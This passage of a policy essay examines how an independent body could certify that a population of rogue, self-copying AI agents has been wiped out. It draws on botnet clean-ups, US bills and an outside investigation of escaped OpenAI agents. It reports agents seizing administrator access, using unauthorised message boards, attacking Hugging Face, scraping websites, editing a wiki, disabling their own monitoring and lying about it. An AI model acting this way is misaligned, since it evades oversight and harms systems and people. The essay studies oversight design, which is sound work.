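So the group never declared Conficker gone. It had suppressed the botnet so that nobody could command it, but millions of machines still carried the worm. *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, a study based on sinkhole data, found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the botnet was neutralised, although the attackers had abandoned it. National anti-botnet centres had made no visible difference to the rate of clean-up. The study suggests that some internet providers may have thought a botnet nobody controlled was too small a threat to act on.

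That decision is reasonable for a provider, but discouraging for anyone who hopes a coalition will eliminate every copy. Members take part while the danger is acute and the effort protects their own customers. Hunting the last 5% of copies is tedious, costs money and brings little credit. A consortium would also have a motive to report suppression as elimination, though this one did not.

The coalition's main success against the Conficker worm was denying its author the domain names he needed to control it, which left the worm idle. A rogue AI may not have this weakness. A population that carries its own model and harness has no author to cut off, so the same approach would not stop it. The coalition's methods would work better against replicators that depend on a central server or a commercial AI service.

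Legal authority made a difference against Coreflood, a later botnet whose software stole what people typed. In April 2011 the FBI announced that it had court permission to delete the software from infected computers whose owners agreed in writing. The botnet shrank by 90% in the United States and by 75% worldwide. These figures do not isolate the effect of the deletions, but the larger drop in the United States is what one would expect when the court's authority ends at the border.

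A certifying body would benefit from using a consortium like the one formed against the Conficker worm for monitoring. Its members could count infections, recognise variants and telephone registries abroad, but they should not sign the certification.

### What was on offer in late 2026

Nobody had set up a certifying body by early December 2026. The US bills that came closest had not become law, but some could be adapted.

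The nearest fit was the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced on 18 November. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, notes that it came amid a run of technology outages. The bill would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent more. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board would need a majority vote to open a review, would not assign civil or criminal liability, and would have no regulatory or enforcement authority. The bill would also set rules on conflicts of interest and access to information. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says that the board would cover attacks linked to AI.

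Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed a stronger board in September. According to CyberScoop, it would have five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and the power to subpoena witnesses. It would employ its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and it could examine near misses. Like the House version, it would not assign fault.

A board needs little enforcement power to certify elimination, and the polio commissions have none. It does need to get records from companies that would prefer not to share them, so Markey's subpoenas matter more than any power to fine.

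The no-fault rule probably helps as well. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to an engineer. A provider would be more willing to admit that it had lost track of forty servers if the board's reports could not be used against it in court, although a prosecutor could still investigate separately.

Both boards have gaps that Congress would have to fill:

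- Their job is to explain how an incident happened. Deciding that one is over would have to be added to it.
- Markey's board would cover AI-led hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. A slow population on cheap home devices might touch neither.
- The House board could decline to take a case. A certifying body should start work automatically when a government imposes containment, or a split vote could leave restrictions in force with nobody assigned to say when they may end.

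Placing the House board in CISA is the more serious problem, because CISA would almost certainly be in the response team.

A third proposal, from Senator Warner's office (2026), would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Members would come from several offices, with NIST, the Commerce Department and CISA each choosing at least one. The board might be good at setting technical criteria, but it would not look like a panel of outsiders.

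The AI Kill Switch Act deals with the start of an incident rather than its end. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes it as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. The Department of Homeland Security would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and could order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

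These thresholds fit commercial services but miss most of the rogue populations that researchers have described. An open-weight model may earn far less than $500 million, and a developer cannot shut down a model running on someone's infected television box. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. Where the bill did apply, someone would later have to lift the resulting order, and a certifying body could advise on when. Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the new Congress begins in January, but it was still in committee in late November.

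The executive branch moved faster than Congress. On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force was to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* lists among its members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. Hoefer reports that the force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and assigned Michael to design the reporting process.

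The day after that assignment, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did and strengthen controls before restarting. A certifying body would want all of these records. The agencies define a "control incident" by an agent's actions against the controls its operator set, which fits the 2026 cases well. A population with no operator would start as such an incident, but the definition would later stop covering it.

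The force would make a poor certifier. Its head runs the intelligence agencies, which may have the best view of foreign networks but are the least able to show the public how they know. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the Justice Department's own task force as coordinating enforcement and acting as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Companies would be wary of confiding in a body in direct contact with prosecutors.

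There is less to build on internationally. The network of AI safety institutes links government testing bodies in roughly ten countries and the European Union. Its members compare methods for evaluating models, and they could agree on how to identify a rogue copy's lineage. But none can inspect another member's data centres, and China is not a member. The US-China dialogue on AI connects the two governments whose companies build most of the leading models. Either government could use it to warn the other that rogue copies had crossed between their networks. But the dialogue has no staff to examine records, and a certificate from the two governments would be a joint political statement.

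### A new body or an old one

The first argument for using an existing body is that a new one might rarely be needed. A dedicated agency might wait ten years for its first case, and good forensic engineers would not stay that long. CISA, the NSA and their counterparts abroad already have staff, clearances and working relations with network operators. A new agency would also have to get through Congress, where it would face a worse fight than the one over a temporary select panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against that panel to protect their own jurisdictions, weeks after the party had won both chambers.

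CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that House Democrats want tougher rules and plan to investigate AI firms, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. A cross-party group has formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues say will act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, drawing on members' contacts in industry and intelligence. The caucus may be useful to Congress, but politicians consulting their contacts would not be a certifying body.

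The case for a new body is that existing agencies have other jobs that could make their certification hard to believe. An agency that defends networks will be judged on how well it defends them, and an intelligence service on how well it handles secrets, so few people might believe either one even if it certified honestly. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that in September a group of experts called for a new federal investigative agency after the summer's breakouts.

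How a body is created matters as much as whether it is new, because a president can abolish a body that an earlier president created by order. President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity called for review boards modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* explains. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together experts from government and industry, was gone by 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* describes four Democratic senators asking the homeland security secretary to bring it back. A certifying body might have to tell a president that restrictions he wants lifted should stay, so it needs to be created by statute.

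The polio commission suggests a compromise between creating a new body and using an existing one. It was new but tiny, and it sat inside an old organisation. It judged evidence that existing institutions collected, rather than building laboratories or hiring its own disease investigators, and it met when there was evidence to judge. An AI equivalent could be a standing commission of perhaps a dozen outsiders, with a small permanent secretariat and a list of specialists it could call on. It would cost little in quiet years, and it could practise on invented outbreaks before it had to judge a real one.

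The polio model's weakness is that the commission depends on what others choose to show it. Health ministries have mostly cooperated, though sometimes slowly, but cloud companies facing lawsuits may not, so an AI commission would need national partners with subpoena power. In the United States, a board like Markey's could fill that role if Congress widened its scope and told it to certify as well as explain. Other countries would need similar bodies, and most have not begun to create them.

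Deciding where to house the international commission is harder. A UN agency would have the broadest membership but little expertise in AI. The institutes' network has the expertise but does not include China. The network looks like the better place to start, because its members could agree on criteria and a reporting format without a treaty, and could open the commission's seats to experts from countries outside the network. The commission would then have no legal power of its own, like the polio commission.

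If an outbreak came before any of this existed, governments would fall back on a special commission. They could prepare with little effort by agreeing in advance on its mandate, a roster of people willing to serve, and the form in which companies would hand over records. Then they would only have the facts of the case to argue about in the first week.

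## Keeping the certifying body independent

A commission of outsiders would still depend on companies for records, and perhaps for computing power and permission to publish. A company that controls any of these can influence the verdict without dictating it. The best-documented example is the investigation that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried out at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

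### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to the investigation on 29 July 2026, sixteen days after the attack ended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them under contract. The team planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, ending on 31 July. OpenAI then invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August.

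The extra visits changed the findings. At first the team had about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning), which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the break-in. For the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196, using a simpler search for agents that had used the unauthorised message board. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) quote Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" at that point. OpenAI widened access after the team pointed out gaps in the data, but it could have declined.

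OpenAI also set the period the team could examine. It chose 26 June as the start because, it said, a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store that day, and 13 July as the end because the attack on Hugging Face stopped then. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the period excluded both. The terms did not let the team check whether a model first gained administrator access on 26 June, or whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone else.

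Within those dates the team agreed to answer seven questions, such as which models took part and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal for investigating such incidents, published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the cybersecurity test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR's proposal, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, also called for investigators to trace the motives behind misbehaviour back to training. The August terms did not include this, or the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

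A certifying body could not work within these limits, because it would have to find out where else the agents went and whether any were still active after the last date.

The team could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for more data and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

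Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they handed most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in a New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. About 5% of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The team saw no sign that the model was lying to them but could not rule it out.

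METR does not take payment from companies for such assessments, and it took none here. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI also controlled how fast the team could use them. At the team's request, it raised the limit in two steps, from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A company could make an investigation shallower by refusing such a request.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the authors could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove anything else that was not already public. The authors state on the first page that, apart from cuts they mention in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report, and they paraphrased some of the others. They also changed some of the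 structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on the draft.

The most useful passage for anyone designing a certifying body is a footnote. In it, the investigators write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. But even without threats, their respectable aim of keeping companies willing to share evidence gave them a reason to be gentle with the company they were examining.

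### The critics and the investigators' reply

Jackson and Ford, writing for the newsletter Transformer the day after publication, credited OpenAI for bringing in respected outsiders. But they objected that the company that built the models, with money and reputation at stake, had decided who investigated and what they saw, and would do so again after the next incident. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, made a similar complaint in The New York Times. His essay, reprinted in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, praised OpenAI for starting the investigation and publishing the findings, but said the company had "frustratingly limited" the investigation's scope. For example, the investigation could not establish whether the agents would have stopped short of taking down a hospital's computers.

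Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement on practical grounds. They think it was very valuable for outsiders to arrive while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. They received over a thousand unredacted transcripts and found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming. If they had refused the terms, probably no independent researcher would have seen those transcripts. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams, point out that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. Cotra agrees with the critics that nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

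Voluntary access was useful in August, but the argument for it does not apply to certification. Readers of an incomplete account of an attack can still learn from the part that investigators saw. But governments would lift restrictions because of a certificate, and the surviving copies could be in the part that nobody showed to the certifying body.

OpenAI's other agreements with outside evaluators in 2026 had different terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier arrangement with METR and Redwood, which overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces Apollo's terms, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent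 at all* (2026) criticises all four agreements. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

| Arrangement | People and time | Control over the work | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring system, 21 July to 11 August | Two researchers, three weeks | OpenAI escorted them and supplied their devices | Only a broad summary is public, and the evaluators could not independently disclose cuts |
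| Hugging Face investigation, 29 July to 16 August | Three researchers, six days | OpenAI set the dates, and the questions were fixed in advance | The authors could state whether cuts affected their conclusions |
| Apollo's assessment, from November | Six people, four months | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to | OpenAI may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo has the most time and the best redaction terms, but it may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. METR's new agreement is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Each evaluator's terms depended on what it could negotiate. A certifying body would be negotiating during an outbreak, with the public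 impatient for an answer, so it needs its terms fixed in law beforehand.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

METR refused a fee, so its experience shows little about what happens when a company pays the people who check it. Good experimental evidence on that comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a different system in a two-year field experiment with 473 plants.

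The researchers picked 233 plants at random for a new audit system and left the others under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also ran back-checks, sending separate technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, mainly those that had been polluting most.

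The experiment tested these changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It does show that formal independence is not enough. The old auditors were separate firms with a legal duty to measure honestly, but their clients could hire someone else the next year.

Some of these measures carry over to rogue AI better than others. A technician can return to the same chimney a few days later and expect a similar reading, but a copy of an AI might have moved to another network by then, so a second team would have to repeat a search almost at once. Paying for accuracy is also harder when a body issues one verdict in ten years. But that verdict would rest on searches of many separate networks, and the body could back-check a random sample of them without showing the second team the first team's results.

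### Rules for a certifying body

The governments that found the commission should appoint its members before any incident, for a single fixed term of perhaps six years, and should be able to remove them only for misconduct. With a single term, members don't have to please those governments to be reappointed. As the researchers did in Gujarat, the secretariat could draw names by lot from its roster to choose the specialists who examine each cloud company. The company could object to a specialist only by showing a specific conflict of interest, and the commission would rule on the objection.

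The money should come from a central fund that every large cloud company and AI developer pays into each year, whether or not an incident affects it. The fund has to cover computing as well as salaries. Examining OpenAI's records cost about $400,000, and at that rate examining the 38 cloud companies in the Heron example would cost about $15 million. That figure is rough, since most cloud companies would have far fewer suspicious transcripts than OpenAI did, and perhaps none. Containment on any scale would cost far more.

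The body's independence also depends on whose computing the fund buys. A body hunting the Heron population should not rely on Heron, or on any single model, to read the logs. It could use models from two unrelated developers and have people check a random sample of each model's reports. This won't remove the problem of credulous AI analysts, because models from different companies might make the same mistakes, but two models are less likely than one to miss a copy.

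The certifying body alone should set the scope of its investigation. OpenAI gave plausible reasons for its dates, but the start date depended on a fact that only OpenAI knew. A certifying body has to be able to move the dates when it finds an earlier copy, and to follow the population into systems that the company considers irrelevant. Companies would reasonably worry about an investigation with no limits. Arnold and Llerena suggest that federal AI investigations should open only on clear triggers and stay tied to the incident. The rule of descent similarly limits certification, since the body could demand only what helps it find members of the named population.

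Some redactions are legitimate, because a report might expose an unfixed security flaw, a customer's data or the details of how a company trains its models. The company should be able to propose cuts and give a reason for each, but the commission should decide, with a quick appeal to a judge who can read the material in private. The law should include Apollo's term against cutting findings because they are unfavourable. It should also give evaluators the right to tell readers that a cut exists and whether it affects the conclusion, and evaluators should not be able to waive that right.

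Conflicts of interest are harder to manage, because few people can do this work and many of them know each other. Miles Brundage, who founded the auditing organisation AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A ban on anyone who had ever worked for an AI company would exclude many of the best candidates. Current business ties are a clearer conflict. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside the company with access like an employee's) and pays for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories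 they assess.

A workable rule might be stricter for commissioners, who vote, than for specialists, who don't. Commissioners should have no financial interest in any AI developer or cloud company and should agree not to work for one for two years after leaving the body. Specialists could have worked in the industry, provided that they publish the names of their past employers and take no part in work involving companies they recently left.

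Evidence disappears quickly, and a commission that arrived only after the hunt would have to accept the response team's account of it. The commission should therefore send observers to the team in the first days, with the right to see everything but no power to give orders. The team would hand over its records and answer questions, but it would not help draft the declaration or vote on it. After weeks of working alongside the team, the observers might come to trust it too much, so they should report to the commissioners and not serve as commissioners themselves.

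These rules deal mainly with companies and hunters. Governments that want restrictions lifted by a particular date can pressure even the best-designed commission, and other measures are needed to protect it from them.

### The draft bill that Anthropic backs

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI laboratories and their most advanced models. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome.

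The bill concerns a few extreme risks, such as a model evading its developer's control, that could foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in harm or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An evaluator who found such a risk to be imminent would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

Anthropic wrote the bill for routine evaluation, and CNA's account does not mention declaring an outbreak over. But officials looking for a certifying body after an outbreak would probably turn first to any existing register of approved evaluators.

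The 72-hour reporting duty is the draft's best feature. An evaluator with unfavorable findings would have to give them to the government, even if the laboratory objected to the timing or tone. The METR team had no such duty and, by its own account, had informal reasons to hold back.

The draft's rule on pay does not solve the problem seen in Gujarat, where a plant could drop an auditor without ever mentioning the readings. Banning payment tied to the outcome stops a laboratory from writing a bonus for good news into the contract, but the laboratory can still decline to hire the same evaluator again. CNA's account and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describe registration with the department but do not mention random assignment or any rule on scope or redaction. If each laboratory may pick any registered evaluator, the evaluators will compete for its business.

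No payment rule would solve a further conflict of interest. An evaluator who had assessed a laboratory's model every year would be a poor judge of whether escaped copies of it were gone, because a surviving population might show that the earlier assessments had missed something. The law should bar anyone who has evaluated a model from certifying the elimination of a population that came from it.

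Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* also reports that the draft would override state rules on third-party audits. Illinois passed such a law in July. From 2028, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. The law has the same weakness, because developers hire the auditors, but the public will at least see the summaries.

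An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done. He also thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds it much weaker than that bill and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

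Two amendments would bring the evaluators much closer to the Gujarat system. Laboratories would pay their fees into a fund, and the Commerce Department would assign evaluators from the register by lot. The laboratories would pay about as much as before. But the department would still control the register, and it is also responsible for promoting American industry, so a judge or an independent panel should have the power to remove evaluators.

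## Getting access to cloud, network and device records

A certifying body that sets its own scope still needs records of what happened within that scope. Cloud companies, internet providers, AI developers and the owners of private machines each hold only some of these records. They keep them for different lengths of time, under the laws of different countries, and mostly for purposes unrelated to finding rogue AI, such as billing.

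### What outsiders can find out

In the autumn of 2026, Asymmetric Security, a small forensics company, showed how much investigators can do without access to cloud, network or device records. Its team spent 48 hours using only public data, such as web archives, to examine reports that OpenAI's agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). According to Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, the activity ran from March to 20 September and involved 55 websites, and most of what the agents collected was public.

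The team established that agents had reached staging environments, which are test versions of websites not meant for public use. Some of these returned data, all of it public as far as the team knew. The team also found requests for private configuration files and for extra records from a US Department of Education database, but no proof that any had worked. Some records had disappeared or were inaccessible, so the team concluded that public information alone could not rule out access to sensitive data.

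Other people had the missing evidence. The websites' server logs would show what the sites sent back, and OpenAI's transcripts would show what the agents did with it. The outside services the agents used also had records, but Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* reports that some accounts there expired after 48 hours and their data was lost.

These agents were fairly easy to follow from outside because they worked through public websites and services that keep public archives. A rogue copy running quietly on a rented server might leave no records an outsider could read.

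### Who holds what

| Records | Holder | How long they usually last | Ordinary legal route in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts, billing and processor use | Cloud company | Account activity 90 days by default at Amazon and Microsoft, billing for years | Subpoena for identity and payment details, court order for the rest |
| Stored files | Cloud company, for its customer | Until the customer deletes them | Search warrant |
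| Traffic and domain-name lookups | Internet provider or lookup service | Days to months, as the company chooses | Court order |
| AI company's logs | AI company | Often about a month for customers' prompts, and not at all under some contracts | Warrant for customers' content, subpoena for the company's own records |
| Private clusters | Owner | As long as the owner chooses | Subpoena or search warrant |
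| Home devices | Owner, sometimes the manufacturer | Often only until the device restarts | Owner's consent or search warrant |

### Cloud accounts and stored files

A copy needs an account to run on a rented server. Opening the account creates a record of a name, an email address, a payment method and the network address the request came from. Starting a server adds an entry to the account's activity log, and the billing system counts the hours for each type of processor. A large model needs graphics processors for as long as it runs, so investigators could look for accounts that had never rented any before and then kept several busy day and night.

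That search would also return many start-ups and students. Billing data shows that a processor is busy but not what it is computing, and cloud companies don't normally look inside a customer's server. The name on the account may belong to somebody whose password an agent stole. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper funded by Microsoft, note that an agent's actions may not map cleanly onto any human operator, and recommend ways to trace its identity and authority from one system to the next. Traceable identities would let investigators rule out lawful agents quickly, but a rogue copy would have no reason to carry one.

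The short retention of activity logs is a worse problem. On 1 October, an investigator with the default 90-day history would have seen nothing from before 3 July, although Asymmetric had traced activity back to March. FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage* explains that a White House budget office memorandum issued in May requires US federal agencies to keep security logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. Governments could ask the same of any company that rents out graphics processors. Account and billing records are small, so keeping them longer would cost little.

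Stored files are easier to search than running servers. The common file formats for open-weight models begin with a list of the model's layers and their dimensions. A scanner that read this list would recognise a further-trained copy of Heron even though its hash had changed. Cloud companies already run similar automatic searches, comparing images that customers upload with fingerprints of known child abuse material. US law requires them to report any such material they find, but the searches are voluntary.

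A file scan would miss weights that a customer had encrypted with a private key. It would also find every lawful copy of the model, so investigators would have to check each hit for signs of the rogue population, such as its harness code or a scheduled task that starts the model. Some of those tasks appear in the account's settings, which the cloud company can read. Others are stored on the server's disk, and the company would need the customer's permission or a warrant to look there.

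### Internet providers

An internet provider can see which addresses a customer's machines connect to, when, and how much data passes. If it kept and checked these records, it would notice a home connection that downloaded a hundred gigabytes of model weights overnight. Encryption hides the content, so a replicator using a commercial AI service would look much like a person using a chatbot. Domain-name lookups show which sites a device tried to reach, but many devices now send their lookups to companies such as Google and Cloudflare, which delete identifiable records within about two days.

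Providers can spot an infected machine more easily when it is trying to infect others. *Early Detection Of Mirai-Like IoT Bots In Large-Scale Networks* (2019) proposes an algorithm that finds infected devices from a sample of a provider's traffic. It works because malware like Mirai scans, trying many addresses to find its next victim. A rogue AI copy that had stopped spreading, or never scanned, would not stand out this way. A certifying body would mostly be looking for such copies, since the response team would already have found the ones that scan.

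Cloud companies and victims also depend on internet providers, because only the provider can identify which customer was using a suspicious home IP address, according to *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012). Where many customers share one address, even the provider needs the exact time of the connection. Providers have little reason to help, because the infection doesn't hurt them and they pay for the notices and support calls. The same paper cites a survey in which Dutch providers contacted only about 10% of their infected customers, though they claimed to notify everyone they knew to be infected. A certifying body could not rely on such providers to help for free, so its central fund should pay for the lookups and calls.

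### AI companies' logs

If a replicator runs on stolen accounts at a commercial AI service, the service's logs would contain the replicator's prompts, the model's replies, the accounts used and the times of use. If the population instead runs an open-weight model, the developer's logs could cover at most the first copy's escape.

NIST, NSA and CISA address that escape in their voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), where they ask developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. A certifying body could use records of those channels to establish when a population began and which model it started with. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists what developers should preserve after an incident, including the weights,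 saved intermediate versions, network logs and actions that the system blocked. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so a company that only rents out servers could reasonably ignore them.

Some customers choose zero data retention, which means the AI company does not store their prompts and outputs. In a 3 December memo, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to ask whether a company's records permit "a reliable account" of what its AI systems did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, reports that the memo tells prosecutors to examine whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable. It also suggests asking whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several companies' systems. The memo creates no new legal duty, but it gives a company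 that might one day want leniency a reason to keep more records.

Logs help only if somebody reads them and acts. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. On-call staff traced it to the agents' message board and decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

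OpenAI's later review of its agents' activity covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and costs more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reports. That daily cost exceeds the value of all the free model use that METR and Redwood received for their investigation. OpenAI is going through its records month by month, according to newmoney's *AI agents*. A certifying body could not wait for such a thorough review, so it would have to search for traces of one named population, such as its accounts and harness code, and read only the matching records.

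### Private clusters and home devices

Universities, banks, hospitals and cryptocurrency miners own clusters of powerful servers that no cloud company manages. A rogue copy running there might leave traces in the software that assigns jobs to processors, on the disks and in administrators' login records. The owner holds all of this data and decides how long to keep it, and a small owner may keep almost nothing.

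Electricity records provide a partial check. A server with eight data-centre processors draws about ten kilowatts at full load, which would stand out in a small office's meter readings but not in a factory's. The readings would not show whether the processors were running a rogue AI or other software. Sellers' records could give investigators a list of the processors' buyers to contact.

Home devices have the worst records. A cheap television box of the kind Anthropic tested may keep no log at all, and it loses whatever is in its memory when unplugged, so investigators would depend on the provider's traffic data and the owner's cooperation. Since 2016 a US judge has been able to issue a single warrant for a remote search of hijacked computers in five or more court districts, which helps when the owners cannot be found. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and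 Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) describes a broader scheme in Japan, where a government research institute looks for vulnerable and infected devices across the country, and participating providers identify and notify the owners.

The best evidence on cleaning such devices is a Mirai study by Cetin and colleagues, in which quarantine cleared 92% of infections. They worked with a Dutch internet provider that put some infected customers in a "walled garden", a restricted connection that blocks ordinary use and tells the customer what to fix. Others received only an email, which *Am I Infected?* (2025) notes had no observable effect. The effective measure was restricting the connection, a kind of containment applied to one household at a time.

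Quarantine would also give the provider a record of which customers have responded. But Mirai was easy to remove because it sits in a device's memory and disappears when the device restarts, which probably explains why so many infections cleared up in households that nobody had warned. A rogue copy that restarted itself from storage would be harder to remove. *Am I Infected?* also cites a survey of 17 people with infected devices, of whom only four managed every step of the repair. A certifying body should therefore count a home device as clean only after the provider or an investigator has checked it again, whatever the owner reports.

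### Why one holder is not enough

ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that AI agents have weakened the systems that monitor them, and that one then falsely denied this to its user. So a certifying body cannot accept a log that the suspected agent could have changed, or the agent's own account of where it has been. It needs to find the same events in records kept by someone the agent did not control.

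Companies' accounts need the same check. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had altered a public wiki only after Reuters reported it, and did not say when it had learned of the episode. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, browsing as a person would, and that the agents' editing stopped the next day. These dates suggest when the company may have learned of the episode, though they do not prove what OpenAI's managers knew.

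In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the log of the system an agent acts on is independent evidence. He co-founded a security company that would benefit from wider use of such logs, but the wiki case supports his argument.

A strong conclusion like the one the Heron declaration drew about 38 cloud companies should rest on at least two sets of records for each network, held by organisations that do not control each other. For a cloud company, the second set could come from the carriers that connect its data centres to the internet, which can confirm how much traffic left and where it went. Records from a cloud company and an AI developer are not always independent, because Google is both, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers whose models they host.

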